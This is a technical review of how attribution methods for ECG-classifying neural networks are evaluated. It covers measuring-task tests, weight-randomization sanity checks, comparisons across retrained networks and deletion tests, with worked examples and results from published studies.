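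The test assumes that the network uses the place where a person would measure. This is doubtful for the limb leads, because a network can also calculate lead III from leads I and II. Three networks could give identical answers for every genuine ECG and still have very different maps, even if the attribution method is perfectly faithful:

| How the network obtains lead III | Spatial specificity of its saliency map |
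|---|---|
| It reads lead III | 1 |
| It subtracts lead I from lead II | 0 |
| It averages the two results above | 1/3 |

Many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which often favours spreading a calculation over several inputs rather than relying on one. If a linear model reproduces lead III from the six limb leads with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, lead III itself receives only 29% of the total absolute weight. When the model reproduces one of the other limb leads instead, that lead's own share is 29% for I and II, and 25% for aVR, aVL and aVF. Deep networks may not behave like this, but the calculation shows that a spatial specificity of 0.25 in a limb lead is compatible with a faithful attribution method and an accurate network.

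The spatial test works better on the chest leads than on the limb leads. Neighbouring chest leads resemble each other, so a network can estimate V3 from V2 and V4, but no formula gives V3 exactly. A network that measures V3 accurately is therefore more likely to use V3 itself. Averaging the spatial score over all 12 leads would hide this difference between chest and limb leads, so each group should have its own score.

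The expected time can also be wrong if the network uses the R-peak as a landmark. Suppose a network outputs the height of the T-wave if the R-peak before it is at least 0.5 mV, and zero otherwise. In a patient with a T-wave of 0.3 mV and an R-peak of 1.5 mV, a slight change to the R-peak doesn't change the output, so saliency gives the T-wave all the importance. Integrated gradients with a flat baseline scales the trace up from zero. The output stays at zero for the first third of the path, until the R-peak reaches 0.5 mV, and then jumps to 0.1 mV, the height of the T-wave at that point. This jump, a third of the final output, is attributed to the R-peak, and the other two thirds to the T-wave.

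Saliency does better on the test here, although its map doesn't show that the network depends on the R-peak. The integrated gradients map is more useful to an auditor who wants to know what could make the network fail. Saliency may have done well in the six experiments partly because it misses this kind of dependence, since a small change at a clear landmark rarely matters.

The height of a wave is the distance between its top and the flat part of the trace, so an accurate network also has to use the flat part, unless preprocessing has already set it to zero. If the network uses it, saliency would highlight a stretch next to the P-wave where a reader sees nothing.

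A failed test therefore shows that at least one of several assumptions is wrong. The method may be unfaithful, the network may measure the wave in another way, or the summary of the map may be unsuitable. To find out which, researchers can alter the recording, for example by replacing lead III with another patient's and leaving leads I and II unchanged. If the predicted height stays the same, the network does not use lead III and a score of zero is correct. If the prediction follows the new lead III, a map that leaves this lead blank is wrong. The altered recording violates the lead arithmetic, so small changes in the output are hard to interpret, but a large and consistent shift is good evidence that the network uses lead III.

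A pass is easier to interpret but not conclusive either. The network could be using lead II minus lead I while an unfaithful method highlights lead III. This seems unlikely in all the chest leads and for all three waves, so the consistency of saliency's results is stronger evidence than any single success.

### Nine methods, two kinds of judge

In *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to more methods and to intervals as well as heights. They trained a residual network to predict these measurements and compared saliency, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and deconvolution. Deconvolution differs from guided backpropagation only in that it ignores whether each ReLU was active for the recording.

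Medical experts judged the heatmaps, which were also scored with a perturbation measure that records how the prediction responds when parts of the signal are changed. No method was consistently the best, and the best choice depended on the measurement, but some methods were clearly inferior. The experts' judgments differed considerably from the perturbation results.

The most important result is that the experts' assessment of the maps disagreed with the perturbation measure. The experts knew where they would measure an interval or a height, so they could judge whether a map matched their own procedure. The perturbation measure tested whether the highlighted parts mattered to the network. If the network used arithmetic relationships between leads, or a landmark, instead of the experts' procedure, a map could do well on the perturbation measure and badly with the experts. But the perturbation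 measure can also be unreliable, because the altered signals may be unlike any ECG in the training data. The disagreement alone therefore does not show which assessment was right.

Storås and colleagues recommend that developers apply several methods to find the most suitable one and work closely with medical experts. The first recommendation needs a rule for choosing among the maps, because keeping the one an expert likes best selects for plausibility. It would be safer to choose the method on measuring tasks, fix all its settings, and only then look at maps for the diagnosis. Agreement among the nine methods would also be weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent methods, since several are closely related.

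Such tests should include intervals because several diagnoses depend on them, but the known answer is harder to define for an interval. One network might measure the PR interval from its start and end, so a correct map would highlight only those two points. Another might detect the flat stretch before the QRS complex and measure its length. Both approaches are reasonable, and a score that accepts only one would penalize a correct map of the other.

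### From measuring to diagnosing

Gumpfer and colleagues object that Wagner's team compared the methods "only indirectly through amplitude regression tasks". The objection is fair, because a method that works on a network trained to measure amplitudes may fail on one trained to diagnose.

The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of saliency because amplitude regression hardly tests one of its weaknesses. A diagnostic score may level off once the sign is obvious, in which case saliency misses the sign, but a predicted height should keep rising as the wave gets taller.

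Diagnoses also depend on more than the height of one wave. A method that can find a P-wave may not handle the absence of one in atrial fibrillation. Finally, the diagnostic network has different weights from the measuring network, even if the design is the same, and it may combine parts of the signal in ways that measuring does not require.

Some results seem to carry over to diagnostic networks. Gumpfer and colleagues compared methods on such networks and found that those taken directly from computer vision strongly followed the height of the signal and overlooked the PR and ST segments. One would expect this weakness from methods that lose a small P-wave next to a tall R-peak. If a method cannot find the P-wave in a network trained only to measure it, there is little reason to trust the method's maps for atrioventricular block, unless an intervention shows that the network did measure the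 wave elsewhere.

But a method that fails on a fine-grained task can still be useful for a coarser one. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) compared 11 methods on networks that detect arrhythmias. Two of its three metrics also depend on a known location. The localization score measures how well the highlighted points match the relevant region, and the pointing game counts how often the highest-scoring point falls inside it. Grad-CAM performed much better than the second-best method. An arrhythmia can show up as an entire abnormal beat, and a map too coarse to separate the P-wave from the QRS complex can still pick out the right beat.

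So the ranking of methods depends on what they have to locate. Arends and colleagues therefore call for sanity checks that fit the task. Success on amplitude regression is a good reason to include a method in an audit, but the auditor still needs evidence from the diagnostic network.

### Building a test for a new model

A test for a new model should start from the features that matter for its diagnosis. For atrioventricular block, the PR interval is a better target than the height of the R-peak. For ischemia, the level of the ST segment is an obvious choice. PTB-XL+ provides many such measurements for public recordings. For P-, Q- and S-waves, it is worth first comparing the measurement programs and excluding recordings on which they disagree strongly, because label errors limit the network's accuracy.

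*XAI4ECG*, the public code from Wagner's team, is a practical starting point. It includes the three amplitude tasks, the LeNet, ResNet and XResNet architectures, and example notebooks for the sanity checks with saliency, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP. It also links to segmentations of the PTB-XL recordings, which a user needs in order to assign importance to the parts of the beat.

The measuring network should resemble the diagnostic model as closely as possible, with the same input length, sampling rate, preprocessing and layers. For an even closer test, the user can freeze the diagnostic model's layers and train only a new output on top of them to predict the measurement. The attribution method then computes the maps for the measurement and the diagnosis through the same frozen weights. This works only if the inner layers have preserved the measurement. If the new output predicts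 P-wave height no better than a constant guess, there is no successful prediction for the map to explain, and the user has to train a separate network.

Researchers should therefore check the model's accuracy on unseen patients before looking at any attribution map. In each lead, the error should be small compared with the normal variation between people. An error of 0.05 mV is minor for a 1.5 mV R-peak but is a third of a 0.15 mV P-wave.

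The next step is to remove, where possible, other ways the network could get the answer. If the diagnostic model can also work with eight leads, using only leads I, II and V1 to V6 ensures that no limb lead can be calculated exactly from the others. Training several networks from different random starting weights shows whether a low score is due to the attribution method or to how one particular network makes the measurement. The user should also run the lead-replacement experiment on every lead with a surprising result.

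An artificial signal gives even more control. The experimenter can add a small bump of random height to a chest lead at a random time and train a network to estimate its height. Because the height is unrelated to the patient, the network cannot infer it from the rest of the recording. A limb lead would be a poor choice because the network could isolate a bump added only to lead III by calculating III − II + I, and a faithful saliency map would then divide the importance equally among the three leads. Even with a chest lead, the network may use the surrounding signal to estimate the trace without the bump, so some importance outside the bump is legitimate. Placing some bumps on flat segments and others on the steep QRS complex also shows whether a method misses small features next to tall waves.

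Before computing the scores, the user should decide on each method's settings, how to treat negative attribution values, and what score counts as a pass. The results should list each lead and wave separately, alongside the scores of a uniform map and a map that follows the signal's amplitude. A method that scores barely higher than the amplitude map on the P-wave is mostly showing where the signal is large.

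## Testing whether the map changes with the model

Tests on the diagnostic network itself have no known answer to check against, so researchers compare maps of the same ECG from different versions of the network. The map should change if they replace the trained weights with random numbers. If they retrain the network from a different random start, one might expect a similar map, although a different one can also be correct.

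### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the weight-randomization test for image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. For an ECG network, the steps are:

1. Compute the attribution map for one ECG and one output of the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers like those a network has before training.
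3. Compute the map again with the same ECG, output and settings, and correlate it with the original.
4. Randomize the next layer down as well, repeat step 3, and continue until no trained weights remain.

Arends and colleagues use the Pearson correlation for step 3. If a_i and b_i are the scores of point *i* on the two maps, and ā and b̄ are the maps' averages:

r = Σ_i (a_i − ā)(b_i − b̄) / √[Σ_i (a_i − ā)² × Σ_i (b_i − b̄)²]

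The result is 1 if the maps differ only in scale and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

The weights contain everything the network has learned from patients. After full randomization, the new network shares only its architecture and the input ECG with the old one. A map that stays the same must come from the architecture and the ECG, so it would have looked the same if the network had learned something else or nothing. A program that marks every steep slope in the trace would also produce an unchanged map, and it would outline the QRS complex in nearly every patient without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues made this comparison with photographs and found that the output of a simple edge detector closely resembled some attribution maps.

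In their experiments, saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed along with the weights, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar to the originals, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random. With signed scores, the correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

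### Ninety networks and twelve methods

Arends and colleagues applied the test to ECGs. They also made comparisons between methods and between retrained networks, and in another experiment they altered the ECG instead of the network. They had 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients, recorded at University Medical Center Utrecht between 1997 and 2020, and used only the median beat of each recording. GE Healthcare's Marquette 12SL program computed the median beats. It also supplied the diagnoses, except where a physician had corrected them.

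They chose nine labels: sinus rhythm (the normal rhythm), sinus bradycardia and sinus tachycardia (the same rhythm, but too slow or too fast), atrial fibrillation, first-degree atrioventricular block, left and right bundle branch block, left ventricular hypertrophy and low QRS voltage. For each label, they trained ten yes-or-no networks with different random starting weights, 90 in total. The mean area under the ROC curve exceeded 0.95 for every label. This area is the probability that a network scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it.

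The 12 methods were saliency, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Shapley sampling, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP. The test set contained 1,351 ECGs from 250 other patients, and the study produced more than 1.5 million maps.

Methods with similar mathematics largely produced similar maps. GradientSHAP and the combination of integrated gradients with SmoothGrad gave nearly the same maps, with a correlation of 0.96. The other methods that use a baseline agreed less closely, with correlations down to 0.34 for DeepLiftSHAP. Saliency and SmoothGrad agreed well with each other. Gradient times input uses the same gradient but did not correlate with either of them. It correlated moderately with the baseline methods. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had a correlation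 of only 0.37, even though the first is a factor in the second. The remaining correlations among the methods that work with inner activations were below 0.10. Correlations between the families were low throughout.

Low correlations between families do not show that any of the methods is wrong, because sensitivity and contribution are different quantities. The way methods treat signs can lower the correlations further. Suppose the signed gradients at four points are 4, −4, 1 and −1. Saliency takes their absolute values, 4, 4, 1 and 1, which have zero correlation with the signed gradients. Arends and colleagues took all 12 methods from Captum, a software package whose saliency function returns absolute values by default. If they kept this default, some of the disagreement they measured is about signs rather than about which points matter.

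A paper that shows a saliency map could have shown an almost unrelated map by using integrated gradients on the same network and ECG, so readers need to know how the researchers chose the method.

### Why some correlation can remain

To save computing time, Arends and colleagues ran the randomization test on a single network, trained to detect atrial fibrillation. The correlation between the new maps and the originals fell for all methods within the first three randomization steps, at about the same rate as the network's accuracy. For most methods it ended near zero. For saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation it fell more slowly and stayed above zero after every layer was random. They conclude that these three methods do not depend fully on what the network has learned, and warn that clinicians might rely on heatmaps unconnected to the prediction.

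This is a lot to conclude from one network. Atrial fibrillation is also an unusual test case, because the P-wave is missing and a median beat does not show the irregular intervals between beats. More importantly, a method that depends heavily on the weights can still leave some correlation for several reasons.

Taking absolute values can change the result of this test. Suppose the scores at four points are 4, −4, 1 and −1 for the trained network and 4, 4, −1 and −1 for the randomized one. The signed correlation is zero. After taking absolute values, both maps become 4, 4, 1 and 1, and the correlation is 1. Randomization reversed the sign of the effect at the second and third points, but both networks still respond more strongly at the first two points than at the last two.

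Sundararajan and Taly (2018) measured this effect for integrated gradients in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, a reply to an early version of the work by Adebayo's team. They used images of handwritten digits with a black baseline. About 80% of the pixels are black, so they score zero for every network, and these shared zeros raise the rank correlation. Without those pixels, the correlation between absolute scores was still about 0.4, because both maps multiply the same pixel values by a gradient. Multiplying the pixels by random numbers gave nearly the same correlation, 0.42. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero. A tall R-wave would have the same effect on absolute scores in an ECG.

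Saliency does not multiply the gradient by the voltage, so its remaining correlation must come from something else, plausibly the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network with one convolutional layer and ReLUs, and found that it depends on which neurons are active around each pixel. The pattern of active neurons changes at edges, so edges show up on the map even if the weights are random. In an ECG, the most obvious edges are the steep slopes of the QRS complex. The median beats are also aligned with one another, so any effect of position in the recording will appear at the same place in every map.

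Smoothing can make a small similarity look large. Suppose two maps share a weak, slowly varying pattern, but nine-tenths of the variance in each is noise that is independent from point to point. Their correlation is 0.10. Before comparing methods, Arends and colleagues applied a 31-point Savitzky–Golay filter, which reduces the variance of such noise to about 7% of its original value and would raise the correlation to about 0.60. On average, smoothing does not create a correlation between unrelated maps. But if Arends and colleagues also smoothed the maps for the randomization test, the correlation that remained after randomization may overstate how much of each original map was independent of training.

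The evidence against guided backpropagation is stronger than the evidence against saliency. Guided backpropagation also failed on photographs, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues in which the method appeared to partly reconstruct its input. Saliency passed on photographs. In the amplitude test by Wagner and colleagues, the saliency map also peaked at a different wave depending on what the network had learned to measure, which could not happen if the map were independent of the weights.

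### What the critics change

Three later papers accept the principle behind the test but dispute how much its result shows. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that pure noise gets a perfect score. A map of random numbers has an expected correlation of zero with any other map, so it appears to change completely when the model is randomized. The gradients of deep networks often resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an unearned advantage. In the paper's image experiments, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did worse than gradient-based methods on the randomization test but were better at finding regions that the prediction depended on.

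Their other objection is that randomization starts at the output, so the early layers stay intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to some part of the signal, the later layers cannot respond to it either, and a faithful map has to leave that part blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group contributes more under random weights in only a few percent of cases.

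Skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of an image network with such connections, its outputs remained clearly correlated with the original ones and the map barely changed. A faithful map should behave this way, because the network itself had changed little. The ECG network of Arends and colleagues also has skip connections, which might explain why some of the correlations fell slowly, but they cannot explain the correlation that remained once no trained layers were left.

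*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) criticizes the choice of task in this test. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so an untrained network may react to it and produce the same map that is correct for the trained network. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which this could not happen. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the relevant object, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both. Guided backpropagation and saliency both passed this version of the test.

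A median beat resembles the digit images because it contains little besides one heartbeat. An untrained network's map is likely to highlight the QRS complex, which is also what a correct map should highlight in bundle branch block. Similar maps from the trained and untrained networks would then not count against the method. Atrioventricular block is a better test case because the relevant interval lies mostly outside the QRS complex. An artificial bump added to a flat segment, as in measuring tasks, would be better still.

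Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One of their versions averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them. Gradient-based methods then scored worse, so noise had probably helped them before. Their other version avoids correlation and compares the trained network with a fully randomized one:

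score = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

H is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores. It is low if most scores fall into a few bins and high if they spread evenly over many. A random network has nothing specific for the map to highlight, so the entropy should rise.

With this version, guided backpropagation moved ahead of saliency and SmoothGrad, and no method was best on all four combinations of network and dataset. A map of random numbers, included as a control, did not always rank last. But the maps from every real method changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass if the only requirement is that the map depends on the weights.

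Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only for that yes-or-no question. All 12 methods in the Utrecht results pass by this standard, since every correlation fell substantially. The remaining correlation for saliency and SmoothGrad is a reason for caution, but it does not make integrated gradients or Grad-CAM the better choice, because a map of random noise would also have ended at zero correlation. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, which uses Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, also reports that randomization greatly degraded its maps. This result rules out maps that ignore the network, but it is weak evidence that the maps are accurate.

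### Retraining from a different start

Arends and colleagues also compared the maps of the ten networks trained for each label. For most methods, the average correlation between two networks was between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest average, 0.29, and SmoothGrad the highest, 0.82. Grad-CAM varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.39. The label made less difference than the method. Averaged over all methods, the correlation ranged from 0.54 for low QRS voltage and hypertrophy to 0.62 for first-degree atrioventricular block.

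Arends and colleagues treat these values as a failure of the methods, citing the axiom of implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues also used to object to LRP and DeepLIFT. The axiom requires identical maps only for networks that give the same output for every possible input.

The retrained networks do not meet this condition. They are about equally accurate, but equally accurate networks can compute different functions. Two networks that each classify about 95% of patients correctly can disagree on as many as 10% of them. Even networks that agree on every patient in the test set may rely on different parts of the ECG. Suppose one network detects low QRS voltage from V4 and another from V5. Their outputs match when the voltage is low in both leads or normal in both, which is usually the case in neighbouring leads. Their outputs would differ on an artificial ECG with a normal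 V4 and a flat V5. A faithful map highlights V4 for the first network and V5 for the second. If each map spreads its scores evenly over the highlighted lead and leaves the other seven blank, the correlation between the two maps is −0.14.

For some methods, the axiom supports the opposite conclusion. Saliency and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline depend only on the function the network computes, so if they give different maps for two retrained networks, the networks must compute different functions. Arends and colleagues themselves suggest that different starting weights lead to different but equally valid internal solutions. Guided Grad-CAM depends on the network's inner layers, so variation in its maps could come from the method, the network or both.

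But the differences between the functions may be unimportant. Two networks with the same overall strategy may differ mainly in the small gradient fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages out. SmoothGrad reached 0.82 on the same 90 networks, so the other methods' lower values do not prove that the networks rely on different waves.

A high correlation is just as ambiguous. The program that marks steep slopes would score a perfect 1 because it ignores the network. SmoothGrad was the most consistent method, but it was also one of the three whose maps stayed partly correlated after randomization, so part of its 0.82 may come from the architecture and the shape of the heartbeat. Reporting stability between retrained networks without the randomization result is therefore risky.

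How much the variation matters depends on the purpose. An auditor wants to know what one network does, so it doesn't matter if another network does something else. A researcher looking for a new sign of disease should worry if the sign appears on the maps of only two networks out of ten.

### The same tests on brain scans

*Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2023) reports similar tests on networks that recognize mental states, such as looking at faces, from functional MRI scans. The tests randomized all weights at once and compared nine methods on three datasets. Maps from saliency, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLiftSHAP changed the most, and those from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed less. The ECG results were nearly the reverse. Saliency and guided backpropagation maps kept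 some correlation, while the correlation for integrated gradients and gradient times input ended near zero.

The similarity measure may explain part of this reversal. Thomas and colleagues used mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence between two maps, linear or not. After randomization, gradient times input is roughly the input multiplied by random numbers. The signs are unpredictable, so the signed correlation averages zero, but the sizes of the scores still follow the input, and mutual information detects this. The choice of measure does not explain why saliency and guided backpropagation did so well on brain scans. The networks in that study had three or four convolutional layers, compared with 22 in the ECG study, and the scans contain nothing like an R-peak.

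Retraining also gave a different result, with the brain maps varying little across ten training runs. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review, describes a study of Alzheimer's disease in which LRP gave the most repeatable maps of four methods. LRP was not among the 12 methods in the Utrecht study. A method's rank on other data is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on a given ECG model.

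### Running and reporting both tests

An auditor should run the randomization test on the audited model for each diagnosis being audited. A fully randomized network is the most useful comparison, because partly randomized networks are hard to interpret. Full randomization has to include the batch normalization layers, which store averages and scales from the training data. It is also worth repeating the test with about ten sets of random weights and reporting how they were drawn. Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with two distributions, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the outcome can depend on the randomization technique.

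The auditor should compute the correlations from unsmoothed maps, using signed scores where the method provides them. If the audit will show readers smoothed or absolute maps, the auditor should test those too. The auditor can check the calculation with two artificial maps. The correlation must stay at 1 for a map of the ECG's absolute voltage, which doesn't depend on the network, and fall to about 0 for a map of fresh random numbers. If a method's signed, unsmoothed map barely changes, the auditor should stop using the method for this model. If the map changes clearly but not completely, the method passes, and the report should give the remaining correlation.

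Retraining requires the training data and code, so an outside auditor depends on the developer for it. Ten networks form 45 pairs, but the report should give a separate result for the nine pairs that include the deployed network, because hospitals will use only that network. It should also state how closely the networks' outputs agree for each patient. Attribution methods that use random sampling need to be repeated on the same network to show how much of the variation comes from the sampling.

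The correlation between the maps of retrained networks is informative only when compared with two reference values. One is the correlation between the maps of untrained networks for the same ECG, which shows how much agreement arises without training. The other is the correlation between the maps of different patients with the same diagnosis, which may be high because the beats line up. If the correlation is 0.60 for retrained networks and 0.55 for untrained ones, training adds little to the agreement.

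An average can hide wide variation, as the large spread for Grad-CAM shows, so the auditor should also report the distribution over patients. An example entry, with invented figures, could read: "We computed signed, unsmoothed integrated gradients for atrial fibrillation, using a flat baseline. The median correlation was 0.03 with ten fully randomized networks, 0.48 with nine retrained networks (0.31 to 0.62 for the middle half of patients), and 0.02 between untrained networks." If the maps of two retrained networks disagree about a wave, the auditor can alter that wave and check whether each network's output changes as its own map implies.

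## Testing whether the highlighted parts matter to the prediction

If a map correctly shows which parts of an ECG a network uses, altering those parts should change the output more than altering other parts. Deletion tests measure this on the audited network without retraining it or needing a known correct map, but the result depends heavily on what replaces the deleted signal.

### Deletion and insertion step by step

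A typical deletion test has five steps:

1. Compute the attribution map for one ECG and one output, and rank all points from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top 1% of points with a filler, such as zeros.
3. Run the network on the altered ECG and record the output.
4. Replace the next 1% and run the network again, up to a chosen share of the recording.
5. Repeat this for many ECGs and plot the average output against the share replaced.

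When the highest-ranked points are removed first, the model's output should drop steeply at the start. Researchers call this order "most relevant first". In the reverse order, "least relevant first", the output should stay stable for as long as possible. An insertion test starts with a recording made entirely of filler and restores the highest-ranked points first, so the output should rise quickly.

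The drop can look very different depending on the measure. If deletion lowers the score z from 6 to 4, the score falls by a third, but the probability only falls from 99.8% to 98.2%. Some studies use the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for a whole group of patients. AUROC can fall because the outputs for healthy patients rise, even if those for ill patients stay the same.

A faithful map can also do badly on this test if the network can make the same prediction without the deleted part. Suppose a network recognizes bundle branch block from a wide QRS complex in either V1 or V6. Deleting the complex in V1 alone doesn't change the prediction, even though the network does use V1.

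### What goes into the gap

The choice of filler matters even in the two-input model used earlier to compare attribution methods, z = 0.2 × R + 2 × ST. For the patient with R = 1.5 mV and ST = 0.1 mV, replacing R with zero lowers z by 0.3 and replacing ST with zero lowers it by 0.2, which are the scores from gradient times input. If the filler is a normal beat with the same R-peak, the drops are 0 and 0.2, which are the scores from integrated gradients with that beat as the baseline. The filler in a deletion test therefore plays the same role as a baseline input, and methods that make the same comparison do better on the test.

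Zeros are the simplest filler, but they create sudden jumps at the edges of the gap. Zero may also not be the signal's level between beats. In *xECGArch*, Goettling, Hammer and colleagues (2024) scaled their ECGs to values between 0 and 1, so zero is probably the bottom of the deepest wave.

Other common fillers are the mean of a short window and linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between the nearest remaining points. Both avoid large jumps but can leave the important sign in place. If the gap covers only a raised ST segment, the interpolated line starts and ends at raised points, so the elevation remains. The model's output would then hardly change, even if ST elevation were the only reason for the diagnosis.

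### When the altered ECG is unlike any real one

The main objection to deletion tests is that the network was not trained on ECGs with missing parts. Its output may change because the input is unfamiliar, even if the deleted part did not matter to the prediction.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a solution called "remove and retrain" in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They delete the top-ranked points from every training and test example, train a new network on the altered data and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on data with these gaps, a drop in accuracy should mean that the deletion removed useful information.

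But the new network is not the one being audited. If the audited network uses V4 and the map correctly highlights V4, the new network can learn to use V5 instead and be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. This is a serious limitation for ECGs, where neighbouring leads overlap and the same beat recurs about ten times in ten seconds.

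Retraining also lets the new network learn from the gaps, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. A map that correctly marks the whole QRS complex would leave a longer gap in patients with bundle branch block, so the new network could diagnose the block from the gap's length. Its accuracy would stay high, so the map would fail the test.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak in small photographs. They trained a network on the masks alone, which show where pixels are missing but contain no pixel values. For one method its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They describe the problem in terms of mutual information, written I:

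I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here x′ is the altered image, C the class and M the mask. The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The test should measure only the first term on the right, the class information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the class information in the mask, and the third can cancel it. If the mask can be fully recovered from the altered image, as it nearly can with a constant filler, the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's class information.

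Their alternative, "remove and debias", hides the mask by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. In an ECG lead, the equivalent rule sets each missing point to the average of the points before and after it, which gives a straight line across the gap.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods. With a constant filler, the rankings from the two deletion orders were unrelated (correlation −0.01 with retraining), but with the new filler the correlation rose to 0.61. The new filler also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were deleted first. They concluded that retraining was unnecessary, and skipping it cut computing time by about 99%. However, agreement between tests doesn't prove that either is right, since they could share a bias.

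### Scattered points and continuous stretches

One shared bias comes from the shape of the map. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each bird photograph at random and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71% when they deleted scattered pixels and 28% when they deleted one rectangle. Neither deletion used information about a network, so the difference came entirely from the shape of the deleted area.

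They then smoothed the maps from several attribution methods. Smoothing with a Gaussian filter improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under remove and retrain and 78 of 81 under remove and debias, even though smoothing does not use the network and so cannot add information about the network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect. Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's proposed method, but the gap closed after smoothing.

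The bias can be even larger in an ECG, because neighbouring points are so similar. At 500 samples per second, forty consecutive points last 80 ms, enough to cover a normal QRS complex, and interpolation replaces the complex with a nearly straight line. If the forty deleted points are instead every second point over 160 ms, each still has an intact neighbour 2 ms away on both sides. Interpolation then restores the complex almost perfectly, so the test removes very little information.

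Replacing highlighted samples with zeros can favour maps whose highlights are scattered. On a tall wave, forty scattered zeros produce a series of spikes, while forty consecutive zeros produce one flat gap. The spikes are probably much less like the signals the network was trained on.

### Twelve methods on median beats

Arends and colleagues ran a deletion test on all 12 of their methods, using a modified version of remove and debias without retraining. They ranked the points by absolute score and replaced 1% of the recording in each of 30 steps, using linear interpolation with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.25). Before any replacement, the mean AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

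| Method used for the ranking | Approximate AUROC after replacing 30% |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 |
| Saliency, gradient times input, DeepLiftSHAP | 0.65 |
| Most other methods | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than guessing. Arends and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's maps are less closely connected to what the network relies on.

The article describes no test in which points are replaced in random order, so these values lack a reference point. If replacing 30% of the points at random leaves the AUROC at 0.95, every method found points that matter to the prediction, but if it lowers the AUROC to 0.75, most methods did no better than chance and Grad-CAM did worse.

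The noise makes a low random result plausible. A median beat is smooth, so noisy points stand out. If the voltages were in millivolts, the noise's standard deviation of 0.25 would equal the upper limit for the amplitude of a normal P-wave. Arends and colleagues added the noise to stop the model from learning a simple linear relationship, but a network that is not retrained cannot learn one. The figure caption also describes multiplying by the noise, which would affect tall waves much more than flat segments.

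Using noise in the test probably helps SmoothGrad and saliency in particular, because both rank points by how sensitive the network is to small changes in them, and the test adds noise at the top-ranked points. Their good results confirm that the network is sensitive at those points but are weaker evidence that the original signal there led to the diagnosis.

Grad-CAM's poor result may partly come from the network's design. Grad-CAM's map has no lead axis, so the test replaces the same moments in all eight leads and leaves the rest of the beat unchanged. The map is also too coarse to rank points within a beat. If the network really halves its time axis every two layers, its last layer has a single value for the whole beat. After only five halvings, each value would still cover 64 ms.

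### Eleven methods on premature beats

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* compared attribution methods using three measures and ranked Grad-CAM first. Suh, Kim and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to recognize whether a single-lead recording of about eight seconds contained a premature beat from the atria or the ventricles. Every beat in the dataset is labeled, so they knew where the abnormal ones were. They tested only recordings that the network correctly classified as abnormal with a probability above 90%.

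The localization score compares the abnormal beats with an equal number of top-ranked points. If A is the set of points in the abnormal beats and B the set of top-ranked points:

localization score = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The pointing game checks only the highest-ranked point. The degradation score uses both deletion orders. Suh and colleagues divided the recording into windows of 16 points (64 ms) and filled each deleted window with its own mean. They scaled the probability to 1 for the original recording and 0 for the fully altered one, then calculated the area between the two curves:

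degradation score = ∫₀¹ [L(s) − M(s)] ds

L(s) is the scaled probability after replacing the least relevant share *s*, and M(s) is the same for the most relevant share. A random ranking should score about zero.

| Method, ordered by average | Localization | Pointing game | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
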